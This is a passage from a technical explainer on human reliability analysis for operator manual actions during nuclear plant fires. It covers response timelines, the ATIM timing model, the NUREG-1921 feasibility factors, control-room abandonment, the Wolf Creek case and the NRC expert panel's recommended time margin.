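| 18:52 | The fault occurs, the reactor trips, and a valve closes and stops the cooling water |
| 19:00 | The tank supplying the injection pumps runs low, but the automatic switch to a larger tank fails |
| 19:24 | The first high-temperature alarm for a reactor coolant pump bearing sounds |
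| 19:31 | The crew discovers the closed valve and reopens it |
| 19:37 | Injection to the seals stops because the first tank is empty |
| 19:46 | The crew discovers that the automatic switch has failed |
| 19:51 | The crew connects the pumps to the larger tank by hand |

The valve was closed for 39 minutes before anyone noticed. The crew reopened it only six minutes before the injection stopped, so the seals had at least one form of cooling throughout.

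The crew took 46 minutes to discover the failed switch and about five more to correct it, including fixing a mistake in the first attempt. A job performance measure would probably have started at 19:46, with an operator who already knew what to do, and left out about 90% of the response time.

The choice of cue also makes a large difference here. The crew reopened the cooling valve 39 minutes after it closed, but only seven minutes after the first high-temperature alarm. If an analyst takes that alarm as the cue, the first 32 minutes count as delay and the response looks quick, even though the seals had no cooling water for all 39 minutes.

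A simulator exercise might not have revealed this problem. The plant's simulator did not reproduce the valve's closure, so training had not prepared operators to expect it, and a crew timed on that simulator would not have had to find it.

The fire also reduced the number of people watching the plant. One control-room operator spent about 30 minutes on the fire procedure, which included coordinating the fire brigades and making notifications. The two operators left at the control panels later told the NRC that they had missed having a third person to make independent checks. Reviewing whether to declare an emergency distracted the shift manager and technical adviser from overseeing the plant. Crew briefings became so frequent that they interrupted the emergency procedures.

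Poor communication also delayed a simpler job. The procedure called for restarting the battery chargers within 30 minutes of losing power, but one stayed off for 39 minutes because the control-room supervisor did not know that an operator was available to restart it. The batteries were rated for one hour, so the crew still had about 21 minutes left when the charger was restarted.

News of the fire also travelled slowly. At 19:02, two security officers found flames in an electrical room and could not reach the control room. They told another security officer and put the fire out within three to five minutes. The fire brigade's commander did not hear about it until 19:38.

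The crew never responded properly to one problem. After the trip, steam continued to flow out of the system and cooled the reactor too quickly. The crew did not recognize how serious this was. The cooling stopped after 33 minutes because an unexpected loss of power closed the steam valves. An average of completed response times would leave out a case like this because the crew never completed the action.

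The Robinson event was not typical. It was serious enough that the NRC sent a special team, which found weaknesses in basic operator skills and several equipment failures. The timings therefore do not measure how much longer the average response takes in a fire, but they show that delays can have causes that a well-run demonstration might miss, including an inaccurate simulator and a supervisor who did not know that help was available.

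### Predicting times from the control-room screen

Researchers are also trying to predict response times without running a new experiment for each action. In *ATIM*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a model for digital control rooms, where operators use a mouse and screens instead of physical switches and dials. The model uses the screen layout to estimate how long an operator takes to complete one step of a procedure. Its structure draws on ACT-R, a general computer model of human perception, thought and movement.

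ATIM uses three measurements:

- **Target salience (TS)** is one divided by the number of items on the screen. A screen with 13 items has a salience of 1/13.
- **Semantic interference density (SID)** is the share of all possible pairs of items whose names are very similar.
- **Distance (D)** is how far the cursor travels, in pixels.

The predicted time in seconds is

T = Kv × (1/TS) × (1 + SID) + a + b × log₂(D/50 + 1) + Kc × SID + α × SID × (1/TS)

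The first term is the time spent searching the screen, which is longer when there are more items and their names are alike. The terms with a and b are the time spent moving the cursor. They follow a version of Fitts's law, in which movement time rises with the logarithm of the distance. The Kc term adds time for telling similar items apart, and the last term adds more time when a screen is both crowded and confusing.

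Xiao and colleagues set the constants by recording students and operators as they read printed procedures and checked values on a simulated nuclear control screen. After discarding 19 outliers, they had 548 successful trials, 381 by students and 167 by operators. They sorted the tasks into easy, moderate and hard, and fitted separate constants for each combination of group and difficulty. They used 70% of the trials for fitting and the rest for testing.

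On the test data, the average error was 3.17 seconds per step. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.664, so the predictions account for about 44% of the variation between steps. Errors were smaller for operators (2.30 seconds) than for students (3.09 seconds), but these two figures appear to come from the full data set, including trials used for fitting.

Some errors were much larger. The model's predictions were off by more than five seconds for 14 of 69 average step times. It predicted 17.5 seconds for one step that took operators 25.5 seconds, and about 11 seconds for another that took students just over two. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people sometimes hesitate, search again or recheck a value, while the model assumes they go through each stage once.

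For an operator doing a task with the average features of the hard group, the fitted constants give about 11.9 seconds, of which 10.4 come from the term for cursor distance. Moving a mouse 800 pixels normally takes a second or two, so that term probably includes time spent on something else, such as reading or checking. The model may still predict the total reasonably well, but it would be risky to conclude that moving two buttons closer together would save several seconds.

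The choice of trials also limits the model's use in HRA, because it excludes failed attempts and extreme times, some of which may reflect interruptions or recording errors. Excluding them is sensible when modelling a normal step, but unusually slow responses matter most when there is little time to spare. The experiment also used a single simulated environment, and the model has no input for time pressure or memory load.

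The *InSight-R* experiment instead looked for steps that took unusually long and might therefore deserve closer study. Xiao and colleagues timed six graduate students on five sets of tasks and offered a reward to the fastest. Errors occurred on 12 routes through the interface, seven of which had relatively long completion times. This is weak support for using slowness as a warning of error, particularly because there were so few participants and none were licensed operators.

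These methods could help designers compare screen layouts before building them, and could eventually estimate the time needed for routine steps within a longer response. They do not yet predict when a crew will realize it needs to act. At Robinson, ATIM could at most have estimated the time to find and check the valve on a screen once an operator had decided to look, not the 39 minutes before the crew discovered the valve was closed.

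## Deciding whether an action can be credited

Analysts can rule out an action that takes longer than the plant allows, but an action can also fail when there is plenty of time, for instance because the operator needs to reach a valve in a burning room. NUREG-1921, by the NRC and EPRI, lists seven factors for analysts to consider in the go/no-go decision: time, staff, cues, procedures and training, access, tools, and whether the equipment still works. One factor can be enough to rule out an action, but more often analysts can do so only after considering all seven together.

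### Reasons other than time

A problem with any of the other six factors can make an action impossible or merely slow it down.

| Factor | The action is infeasible if | The action takes longer if |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | It needs more people than the shift can spare | People have to come from distant parts of the plant or finish other work first |
| Cues | The fire has destroyed every sign that the action is needed | The crew has to check doubtful readings against other instruments |
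| Procedures and training | Operators have no instructions or training for it, and nothing else shows they could do it | The crew has to work through several procedures to reach the right step |
| Access | The equipment is in the burning area, or the fire blocks every route | Operators have to take a detour, step over hoses or unlock doors |
| Tools | An essential item is missing or does not work | Operators have to fetch a ladder or put on protective gear |
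| Equipment | Fire damage means it will not work whatever the operator does | Operators have to move it by hand |

When counting the staff available for an action, the analyst leaves out anyone who has another job during the fire. A member of the fire brigade, for example, cannot also be responsible for closing a valve. In Supplement 1 to the guidelines, the NRC and EPRI describe a plant with a minimum shift of ten people, five of whom are field operators. Three of those five are in the fire brigade, which leaves two for work elsewhere in the plant.

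In HRA, analysts assume that operators act only in response to a cue. They therefore trace the cables of the instruments that operators rely on, and if a fire would cut off an essential reading, they model the action as failed for that fire. The same action can be credited for fires in some rooms but not others.

False readings need similar treatment. A false high-temperature alarm, for example, could lead operators to shut down a healthy pump, so analysts typically treat that pump as unavailable in any fire that could set off the alarm. The timing of the action also matters, because a false signal early in a fire may have stopped by the time the crew needs the reading.

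Analysts can credit an action that has no written procedure if it is a routine skill and a walk-through, a talk-through or an existing training exercise shows that operators can apply it. Even with a written procedure, fire actions deserve more scrutiny than actions from the emergency procedures, which plants test in simulators and drills. Fire procedures have not had the same level of validation.

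If the fire blocks access to the equipment, the crew may be able to achieve the same result somewhere else, for example by pulling fuses instead of closing a valve by hand. They may also be able to walk through the area once the fire is out.

Operators cannot overcome some equipment damage. In a "hot short", a damaged cable touches a live one and sends a false command to equipment. This can drive a motor-operated valve so far past its seat that nobody can open it, even by hand. The 2005 guidance, NUREG/CR-6850, listed such valves among the cases that deserve little or no credit. The NRC and EPRI later added exceptions for several of these cases, but none for damaged equipment.

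The guidance is less consistent about smoke. NUREG/CR-6850 gave almost no chance of success to tasks that require a lot of communication through breathing apparatus. NUREG-1921 allows some credit after careful analysis, because newer apparatus has built-in communication devices and people may have time to step outside the smoke to talk. The NRC's 2004 expert panel was stricter and held that an action should get no credit if smoke could significantly affect visibility. An analyst who treats smoke only as a delay therefore needs evidence that operators could still find and work the equipment.

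### A cooling-water example

Many actions involve several people who have to wait for one another. At its second meeting, in May 2004, the panel considered a fire that threatens the component cooling water system, which carries heat away from other plant equipment. The system has two trains, A and B. The fire could disable all of train A, which is running, and move some of train B's valves, but it cannot damage train B's pump.

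The crew switches to train B as a precaution. It also cuts the power to three of train B's valves so that the fire cannot move them, closes a valve connecting the two trains, and disconnects train A's pump. The NRC assumed these times:

| Step | Who | What happens | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control room | Detects and locates the fire | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Both field operators | Reach the control room and get the procedure and instructions | 3 | 8 |
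| 3 | Both field operators | Walk to their separate locations and call in by radio | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | Control room | Starts train B, stops train A and tells operator 1 to proceed | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | Operator 1 | Pulls three breakers and reports; the control room tells operator 2 to proceed | 3 | 16 |
| 6 | Operator 2 | Closes the connecting valve and reports | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | Operator 1 | Walks to a second electrical room, disconnects train A's pump and reports | 3 | 23 |
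| 8 | Control room | Checks the system and releases both operators | 1 | 24 |

Operator 1 cannot pull the breakers until the control room has train B running. Operator 2 is in position at minute 12 but has to wait until minute 16 for permission to close the valve. The whole job takes 24 minutes, and would still take 24 if operator 2 finished the walk two minutes sooner. It would take 26 if operator 1 needed two more minutes to pull the breakers.

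The total is slightly conservative because it counts steps 6 and 7 one after the other. In the NRC's description, operator 1 walks to the second electrical room while operator 2 is closing the valve. If the steps overlap, the job takes 21 minutes.

In a harder version, the fire has already closed three of train B's valves when operator 1 arrives. Reopening them and restoring the flow adds 12 minutes to step 5. The panel was short of time and dropped steps 7 and 8 because they had little effect, so the total became 24 + 12 − 4 = 32 minutes. A plant would still have to do those steps, and including them gives 36 minutes, or 33 if steps 6 and 7 overlap.

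The panel used both versions to judge how much time to add for delays that a demonstration would miss. It did not set a deadline. If 30 minutes were available, the original job would have a margin of (30 − 24) / 24, or 25%, but even the shortened version of the harder job would be infeasible. As with the relief-valve fuses, the plant could use the shorter time only if the fire was unlikely to move the valves first.

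### Actions that share people or time

Two actions can each be feasible alone but not together. Suppose one operator must complete two actions within 25 minutes, and each takes 15 minutes. Each action alone has a time margin of 67%, but together they take 30 minutes. A second operator would solve the problem only if neither action had to wait for the other.

On the ten-person shift described earlier, the cooling-water job would occupy both field operators who were not fighting the fire. If the same fire required someone to start a pump elsewhere within 15 minutes, nobody would be free to do it. An analyst who compared the time available and the time required for each action separately would miss this conflict.

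An analyst therefore needs a timeline for the whole scenario, showing where each person is and whom they are waiting for. It has to include work that does nothing to prevent core damage but still keeps people busy. In one example from Supplement 1, the procedure has operators close steam valves that a loss of power has already closed. The NRC and EPRI keep this job on the timeline because the operators doing it cannot help anyone else.

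The timeline also includes any conversations the action depends on. In another example, an operator starts a pump to put water into the reactor system but has no flow gauge nearby, so he or she has to radio a colleague who can read the flow. If that call fails, the action fails, even if the pump is running.

### Leaving the main control room

Sharing people and time is hardest when a fire forces the crew to leave the main control room. The supervisor then directs the plant from a remote shutdown panel, which usually has fewer controls and readings, while other operators work equipment in several places. In addition to the seven factors, Supplement 1 therefore requires a plan for who is in command after the crew leaves and a means of communication that the fire will not disable.

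A crew may have to leave the control room because smoke makes it uninhabitable or because the fire has cut off too many of the controls. For smoke, analysts assume that the crew will leave, usually within a minute of conditions becoming intolerable. Loss of control is harder to analyze, because the room may still be comfortable and the crew has to recognize that it cannot control the plant from there.

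Supplement 1 divides the response into three phases: before the cue to consider leaving, while the crew decides, and after the decision. In one example, a fire starts in the room where the plant's control cables come together. The crew follows its emergency procedures until minute 6, when it opens the abandonment procedure and reads that it should leave if it has no way to remove decay heat from the control room. It checks the failed systems and decides to leave at minute 15. It then has four jobs to do:

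| Job | Finished at | Deadline | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up instruments at the remote panel | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Restore water to the steam generators | 28 minutes | 50 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Close the main steam valves | 34 minutes | 69 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Restore water injection to the reactor system | 37 minutes | 90 minutes | 53 minutes |

If a later decision delayed all four jobs equally, the crew could decide as late as minute 31 and still meet every deadline. Setting up the instruments determines this limit, although it takes only two minutes once the crew reaches the panel, so an analyst who looked only for the longest job would have missed it.

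To find the time available for the decision, the analyst starts with the overall deadline and works backwards:

Time to decide = Tsw − Tdelay − time required after the decision

The NRC and EPRI give an example in which a fire stops all feedwater and the crew has 60 minutes to restore it. Restoring it takes 25 minutes once the crew decides to leave, so it must decide by minute 35. But the operators say they would first try to cool the reactor by feed and bleed, and would not know that this had failed until minute 45. The time to decide is 60 − 45 − 25 = −10 minutes, so the crew would be too late even if it left as soon as it knew that feed and bleed had failed.

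In two other examples, the crew has very little time even without such a delay. In a pressurized-water reactor with a 60-minute window, the crew needs 15 minutes to take control at the remote panel, 15 to restore feedwater and 20 to restore injection. That leaves 10 minutes from the start of the fire for the cue to appear and the crew to decide. In a boiling-water reactor, the window is 20 minutes and the work takes 17, leaving three minutes. A crew that decided at minute 15, as in the earlier example, would miss both deadlines.

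If the crew in the boiling-water reactor decided in exactly three minutes, Supplement 1 would count the scenario as technically feasible, because it accepts a margin of zero. The scenario would be infeasible under the stricter test in NUREG-1921. Supplement 1 gives these margins in minutes, on the grounds that percentages can mislead for very short and very long actions.

Operators tend to regard leaving the control room as a last resort. The NRC and EPRI warn analysts to expect operators to say, "I will never leave the control room on loss of control." Operators' training and experience lead them to expect that enough controls will survive a fire to run the plant from the control room. Abandonment exercises usually begin with the instructor telling the crew to leave, so operators do not practise making the decision. According to the 2020 supplement, the procedure at most US plants does not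 define loss of control and leaves the decision to the crew's judgment.

Staying in the control room is the better choice in some serious fires, so this reluctance to leave is not necessarily a mistake. Leaving can also create immediate problems. In a smoke example in Supplement 1, the crew follows the procedure and stops the feedwater pumps and disconnects outside power before leaving, then has to restore feedwater from elsewhere. But once the crew can no longer save the plant from the control room, staying longer reduces the time available for the work outside.

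The NRC and EPRI therefore suggest that analysts interview several crews about specific sets of failures, showing them which readings they would still have and which they would lose. If the interviews do not show a consistent understanding of what counts as loss of control, and the analyst cannot otherwise justify one, abandonment for that reason gets no credit. This rule is sensible because an analyst who knows the full list of failures can easily see that the crew should leave, while the crew would be discovering those failures one at a time.

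### A plant's decision

Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation's *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* (2014) shows how a pressurized-water reactor plant in Kansas applied the NRC's criteria. A fire in one corridor could damage the control cables of three valves that release steam from the steam generators. The valves might then open or close when they should not, and an operator would have to control them by hand from another area.

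The company makes one operator on each shift responsible for manual actions during fires. This operator has no control-room, fire-brigade, security or emergency-planning duties. The operator carries a radio, a flashlight, a cutting tool, a master key and a key to the valve controls. When the fire brigade is called out, the operator goes to the control room for instructions.

The company's estimate starts when the fire does:

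| Part of the response | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Smoke detectors respond | 4 |
| Control room identifies the need for action | 7 |
| Operator deals with the three valves | 27 |
| Allowance for delays | 26 |
| Total | 64 |

Several operators walked through the work, and the company concluded that each valve would take nine minutes, starting from a room beside the control room. The 26-minute allowance for delays includes 15 minutes for three walks back to the control room, in case the fire disables both the radios and the public address system. The other 11 minutes cover repeating instructions, unlocking doors, entering the radiation-controlled area and differences between people.

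According to the company's analysis, the valves can stay in the wrong position for at least 200 minutes without harming the reactor. That leaves 200 − 64 = 136 minutes to spare, so the company judged the actions feasible and reliable. The equation in NUREG-1921 gives a margin of (196 − 34) / 34, or 476%, if the four minutes of detection count as delay and the allowance is left out. Including the allowance in the time required reduces the margin to (196 − 60) / 60, or 227%.

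The other factors were also favourable. The pressure gauges that would reveal a valve failure are safe from this fire, and the route avoids the burning corridor. An open valve would make the work area hot and humid, but operators had already isolated such valves while working even closer to the discharge pipe.

The weakest figure is the seven-minute estimate for diagnosis, which the company based on the layout of the procedure and crews' performance in fire drills. Even if diagnosis took 39 minutes, as it did for the closed valve at Robinson, 104 minutes would remain, so the decision does not depend on the estimate being right.

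The case was also easy, because the company's analysis found that the reactor could remain in hot standby (safely shut down but still hot) even if nobody closed the three valves. The example is more useful for learning how to document a decision than how to make a close one.

The NRC approved an earlier revision of the evaluation in December 2010. Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation needs the agency's approval again if it adds a manual action for equipment required for hot standby or cuts the time margin of such an action by more than 10%.

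### What to do about an infeasible action

When an action is infeasible, the analyst can often leave its HEP at 1.0 because the scenario adds little to the plant's risk. That may be unacceptable if the action is the only way to prevent core damage in an important scenario, which can happen when the crew has to leave the control room. In such cases, the NRC and EPRI expect analysts to help design a change to the plant or its procedures.

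The right change depends on why the action fails. More staff can help if one person has too many tasks, but not if people spend most of the time waiting. In the original cooling-water job, a third field operator could disconnect train A's pump while operator 2 closed the connecting valve. This would save at most three minutes, and nothing if operator 1 was already free to disconnect the pump then. Extra people would be more useful in the harder version, if they could reopen the three valves at the same time.

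Some actions take too long no matter how many people are available. At one plant, a fire could open 11 relief valves at once, leaving 13 minutes before core damage. Closing one valve from outside the control room would take about 15 minutes, so the crew would be too late even with an operator for every valve.

Keeping tools and keys nearby means operators don't have to fetch or search for them. The Wolf Creek operator carries them, and another plant keeps emergency tools in a locker at its remote shutdown panel and checks the contents every three months. This costs little, but it saves at most the time operators would have spent collecting the items.

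Better procedures can save more time. In the feedwater example, the crew recognized the need to leave at minute 45, ten minutes too late. If a written rule based on the loss of feedwater gave the crew that cue by minute 30, they would have 60 − 30 − 25 = 5 minutes to decide. A plant can also postpone steps that only make restarting the reactor easier. Operations staff may resist such changes, and the NRC and EPRI suggest using the timeline to show them why the present procedure fails.

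The calculated deadline may also be too early. After a 2005 inspection in which the NRC objected to its reliance on manual actions, Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation reviewed the electrical faults that made the actions necessary, but the review did not eliminate any of the actions. New calculations of how the plant would behave eliminated some by showing that the reactor could reach and stay in hot standby without them. More accurate calculations can also shorten a deadline, so analysts should not assume that they will solve the problem.

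If operators cannot act in time, the plant can change the equipment so that they do not have to. Wolf Creek rerouted cables, moved an instrument, created a new fire area and put fire barriers around some cables. Some of these changes removed the need for a manual action, while others made the remaining actions easier. In the corridor with the three steam valves, the company judged it impractical to wrap the cables or upgrade their protection because of the distance and the lack of space.

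A plant can also add a backup system or make an action automatic. This removes the time people need to notice the problem, decide and travel, but it works only if the same fire cannot disable the new equipment.

### Why analysts repeat the decision

The first go/no-go decision relies on incomplete information, because tracing cables and working out how each could fail is slow, and detailed fire modelling usually comes later still. An analyst may at first accept that a crew will have a pressure reading because the plant has many pressure gauges, then discover that one fire could damage the cables to all of them.

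Starting with rough assumptions also saves work. Analysts first run the fire PRA with no credit for infeasible actions or for leaving the control room. The results show which fires contribute most to the risk, so the analysts can concentrate on the actions that would matter in those fires.

Analysts can also credit the crew with more time by replacing the pessimistic assumption that fire damage is immediate. In Supplement 1, the NRC and EPRI describe a plant where the crew has 60 minutes to restore feedwater if the pumps fail immediately, but at least 80 minutes if the pumps run for the first 20. In the pressurized-water example, where the work after leaving takes 50 minutes, a similar extension would give the crew 30 minutes to decide instead of 10.

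If a plant gives an operator an extra job to make one scenario feasible, that operator may no longer be available for the actions required in another. The analyst therefore has to check every scenario that depends on the same person.

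## How much spare time to require

If an action takes 15 minutes in a demonstration and must be finished within 16, it is feasible, but one locked door could make the operator late. A reviewer deciding whether to accept the action in place of a fire barrier has to judge how much spare time is enough. In 2004 an NRC expert panel recommended that the available time be at least twice the demonstrated time, a margin of 100%. The NRC included that figure in its explanation of a proposed rule, but later dropped the rule.

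### What the spare time has to cover

Spare time allows for factors that an analyst cannot measure directly. A demonstration leaves out smoke, faulty radios and other effects of a real fire, and the crew that performs it may be faster than the crew on duty when a fire starts. NUREG-1852, in which the NRC published the panel's work, also lists some less obvious causes of delay. The demonstration may not reveal a gap in training, or the procedure may be wrong for a situation that its writers did not foresee. People in a real fire also feel a time pressure that an exercise does not create.

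Operators also need time to correct mistakes. Someone might pull the wrong breaker and find out only when control room staff check the result. The panel expected such slips to be rare and to be noticed by operators, who must confirm that each action worked. But plant staff are unlikely to simulate a slip and its correction in a demonstration, so the panel wanted the time margin to allow for them.

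How much margin a plant needs depends on how it determined the other two times. At its second meeting, the panel decided that analysts should account for differences between fires by assuming the worst reasonable case when they calculate the time available. It also wanted plants to make demonstrations as difficult as a real fire could reasonably be. The margin then has to cover only whatever these two steps don't account for.

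The NRC also expects the analysis to match the difficulty of the job. If operators have several hours for a simple task well away from the fire, a short explanation is enough. If they have only tens of minutes for a task involving several people, the NRC accepts that a yes-or-no test may not settle the question.

A single margin for a whole response can hide a shortage of time early on. Suppose one operator does two ten-minute jobs in a row, with deadlines at 12 and 60 minutes. The margin over both jobs is (60 − 20) / 20, or 200%, but for the first job it is only 20%. NUREG-1852 allows either one overall margin or several, depending on the actions. Here the analyst would need a separate margin for each job.

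### The 2004 expert panel

In January 2004, NRC staff and contractors agreed to use a time margin as the test of reliability in a planned rule on operator manual actions. They wanted "a high confidence of a low probability of failure", for example 95% confidence that an action would fail no more than once in 100 attempts. They considered exact targets impractical, so these figures only illustrated for the experts the kind of assurance the NRC wanted.

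The NRC wanted to derive the margin from data but found none it could use. It judged the time limits in ANSI/ANS-58.8, an industry standard for operator actions, too broad and probably too cautious. Fire guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, advised analysts not to dismiss a scenario as unimportant if the crew had less than an hour and the action would take more than half of the time available. This implies a preference for twice the time needed. However, NEI was referring to estimated times, which are often too short, while the NRC needed a margin to add to demonstrated times.

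The NRC therefore turned to expert judgment. Five of the six panel members worked for the agency, and the sixth was an independent consultant on fire and flood risk. The panel included a former senior reactor operator, experienced inspectors, an engineering psychologist and specialists in PRA. It met for two days in April and two in May. For the first case, facilitators described the action and its likely delays, and each expert privately estimated how much time to add. The experts then explained their estimates to one another and privately estimated again. The panel shortened this process in later cases for lack of time.

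Two of the four cases used the relief-valve fuses and two used the cooling-water job, both described earlier. The base times are the assumed demonstration times.

| Case | Base time | Time added | Total divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the fuses as a precaution, first estimates | 9 minutes | 1 to 30 minutes | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Pull the fuses as a precaution, revised estimates | 9 minutes | 9 to 18 minutes | 2.0 to 3.0 |
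| Pull the fuses after the relief valves open | 4.5 minutes | 7.5 to 25 minutes | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Switch cooling-water trains as a precaution | 24 minutes | About 6 to 24 minutes | 1.25 to 2 |
| Switch trains after the fire has closed three valves | 32 minutes | 11 to 27.5 minutes | 1.35 to 1.86 |

When the experts first considered pulling the fuses as a precaution, one added 1 minute and another added 30. After the discussion, four added 9 or 10 minutes, one added 12 and one added 18. The panel was converging on a factor of about 2, which would raise the nine minutes to 18. That is within the 20 minutes available, so the action would pass.

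In the reactive version, the crew waits for signs that the relief valves have opened. Timing starts at that point, so the five minutes spent finding the fire are not counted. Recognizing the problem and contacting an operator takes 1.5 minutes, and the operator needs another 3 minutes to reach the cabinet, pull the fuses and report back. Four experts added 7.5 or 8.5 minutes to this 4.5-minute base, and a fifth added 25. The sixth added 13 minutes, but to a base of 11.5 minutes that included finding the fire. The panel did this exercise at the end of its second day and had no time to revise the estimates.

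The estimates for the cooling-water job were proportionally smaller. When the crew switched trains as a precaution, the experts added about 50% on average. After discussing their reasons, many thought a factor of 1.5 to 2 might be reasonable, but they also remembered the larger factors from the relief-valve cases.

In the harder cooling-water case, the experts no longer had to allow for differences between fires, because the panel had accounted for those in the time available. They added 6.2 to 14.5 minutes for the shortcomings of a demonstration and 5 to 13 minutes for differences between people, for a total of 11.2 to 27.5 minutes. The NRC describes this as an increase of roughly 50 to 100%, but on a base of 32 minutes it is 35 to 86%. The NRC got the totals by adding the lowest figures for each step together and doing the same with the highest, so any one expert's range may have been narrower.

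The panel settled on a single factor of at least 2 for all manual actions during fires, whether preventive or reactive, provided that the plant met the other criteria, ran a sound demonstration and calculated the time available properly. It based this figure on the example cases, the list of likely delays and the need for time to correct mistakes. It considered separate margins for simple and complex jobs but decided against them because a multiplier already gives longer jobs more extra time.

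### How well the factor of 2 holds up

The relief-valve estimates support treating a factor of 2 as a minimum more than as a sufficient margin. When the crew pulled the fuses as a precaution, the lowest of the six revised factors was 2. Two experts estimated totals of 21 and 27 minutes, which would miss the 20-minute deadline, whereas doubling the nine minutes gives 18 and meets it. In the reactive case, every expert's factor was above 2. Only the cooling-water estimates fell below 2.

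The experts' discussion narrowed the range of added time in the precautionary fuse case from 29 minutes to 9. Some of this narrowing was useful, because the experts could correct misunderstandings about which delays to count. But agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than six independent estimates that agree. The NRC warns that seeking consensus can eliminate minority views and that one dominant member can have too much influence. In this case, though, the median addition changed little, from 8.75 minutes before the discussion to 10 afterwards, so the experts' first estimates also supported a factor of about 2.

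A more serious weakness is that the panel had no timings from comparable fires to check its estimates against. It considered only two basic jobs, and the facilitators judged the results too limited for a strict statistical analysis.

The Halden simulator study provides a partial check on one part of the margin, the allowance for differences between crews. The slowest crew took more than twice as long as the fastest. If a plant had used the fastest crew for its demonstration, doubling that crew's time would not quite have covered the slowest crew, even without smoke or faulty equipment. Doubling a typical crew's time would have left more room. The comparison is imperfect because the Halden crews worked in a control room rather than operating equipment elsewhere in the plant.

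### The proposed rule and its withdrawal

The panel's figure appeared in the NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005), a rule the agency proposed that March. The rule would have given older plants a fourth way to comply with Appendix R, in addition to the three combinations of barriers, distance and fire suppression. A plant could have relied on manual actions without applying for an exemption if the actions met the NRC's criteria and the area where the fire might occur had detectors and automatic suppression.

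The proposed regulation required a margin that "reasonably accounts for all important variables" but did not include a number. The factor of at least 2 was in the accompanying explanation. The NRC wanted a margin partly because it had agreed with commenters that requiring every crew to demonstrate every action under all conditions was too restrictive. The extra time would allow one crew's demonstration to represent the others.

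The NRC asked the public whether a range of factors, such as 2 to 4, would be better than a single one. It also asked whether very short jobs should have a minimum amount of added time, such as 10 minutes, and whether cautious assumptions about the deadline could provide some of the margin. It suggested that a job involving several people might need a different factor from a single action by one person. In the panel's estimates, the job with several people had the smaller factor, possibly because it was also longer.

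Even with a time margin, the NRC did not want to rely on people alone. It wrote that experience in nuclear and other industries showed people to be much less reliable than a three-hour fire barrier. This was one reason it required automatic suppression alongside manual actions.

The NRC had withdrawn the rule by the end of June 2006. It had hoped the rule would avoid a large number of exemption requests, but the industry indicated that it would not significantly reduce them, according to the NRC's replies to comments on a draft of NUREG-1852. The NRC says that doubts about the criteria for feasibility and reliability were not the reason for the withdrawal. The industry had also objected strongly to a fixed margin, and the NRC had responded by letting plants develop their own estimates. After the withdrawal, plants with unapproved manual actions could install the required protection, apply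 for an exemption or move to a separate set of risk-informed fire rules.

When the NRC published NUREG-1852 in 2007, it kept the panel's work as an appendix to illustrate how analysts might think about delays. NUREG-1852 states that plants do not always have to show a factor of 2. A plant can instead use a deliberately long estimate of the time required, or add minutes to the demonstrated time for each likely delay. Wolf Creek's estimate for its steam valves resembles the second approach. The company's 26-minute allowance is about three-quarters of the 34 minutes it estimated for diagnosis and work, so it adds somewhat less than doubling would.

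### The industry's objections

NEI, the Tennessee Valley Authority (which operates nuclear plants), and a group representing owners of boiling-water reactors all criticized the draft of NUREG-1852. One of their main complaints was that it added caution to an already cautious analysis. Plants assume that a fire does all the damage it could do and that operators must perform every resulting action. NEI argued that this already provides enough margin. The NRC replied that the uncertainties are real and that a plant may need little or no extra time if it can show that its assumptions cover them.

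The owners' group said it was impossible to work out every delay that a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio might cause. The NRC replied that this was difficult but not impossible. A plant could find the longest time needed to fetch a key or a tool, for instance, and use that figure for most of its actions. It would need more detailed estimates only for actions that failed with that figure. But the NRC accepted the group's point about temporary conditions that are unlikely to coincide with a fire, and limited the guidance to conditions typical at the plant.

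NEI also objected to considering differences between crews, partly because operators already have to meet standards of competence and fitness. The NRC answered that people who meet those standards still vary, and the Halden results support this.

Another complaint was that the NRC required more of manual actions during fires than of operator actions in other accidents. The NRC's reason was that these actions may replace a barrier between redundant sets of equipment. Without the barrier, one fire could damage both sets, and the plant would then depend on the action succeeding.

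The owners' group argued that the reduction in risk did not justify the effort. It estimated that a damaging fire occurs in a typical fire area about once in 10,000 years. The NRC replied that a yes-or-no review has to cover all actions because it cannot rank them by risk. It added that plants wanting to use risk estimates could move to the risk-informed rules.

The Tennessee Valley Authority wanted the margin to depend on how good a plant's fire detection and suppression are. The NRC replied that manual actions must be feasible and reliable, but did not address whether better suppression should reduce the margin. It had acknowledged in 2005 that automatic suppression may give operators more time by delaying damage. A plant could reasonably account for that delay in the time available rather than in the margin.

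NEI criticized the expert panel for consisting entirely of NRC staff and contractors, with too many PRA specialists. The NRC replied that the panel included a former reactor operator, inspectors and a human factors specialist. Their experience answers part of the criticism, but no panel member was working for a plant at the time.

NEI also predicted that analysts and regulators would use the factor of 2 by default, because the guidance offered no other clear number. It gave the example of getting people into position for a remote shutdown, which might realistically take 30 minutes but which analysts could estimate at an hour if they included every possible delay. NEI said many plants would not have that much time. The NRC replied that the appendix is not binding on plants or reviewers, and that it had made the guidance flexible because the industry had rejected a fixed margin.

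### A multiplier or a fixed number of minutes

The choice between multiplying the demonstrated time and adding a fixed number of minutes makes a large difference for very short and very long jobs:

| Rule | Time needed for a 4-minute job | Time needed for a 4-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Double the demonstrated time | 8 minutes | 8 hours |
| Add 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Requiring twice the time needed gives a four-minute job only four spare minutes, which an operator could easily spend looking for a key. It gives a four-hour job four spare hours, probably far more than it needs. Requiring ten extra minutes instead gives the short job a margin of 250% and the long job about 4%.

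A fixed addition suits delays that happen once, however long the job is, such as finding a key, putting on breathing apparatus or replacing a radio. A multiplier suits conditions that slow people down throughout the job, such as heat, poor light or wearing a mask. If a mask makes work take 25% longer, it adds one minute to a 4-minute job and an hour to a 4-hour job.

The panel's estimates suggest that its experts had both kinds of delay in mind. They typically added 7.5 minutes to the 4.5-minute job, 10 minutes to the 9-minute job and 12 minutes to the 24-minute job. For the 32-minute job, the middle of the range of additions was about 19 minutes. The longest job was about seven times as long as the shortest, but its addition was only about two and a half times as large.

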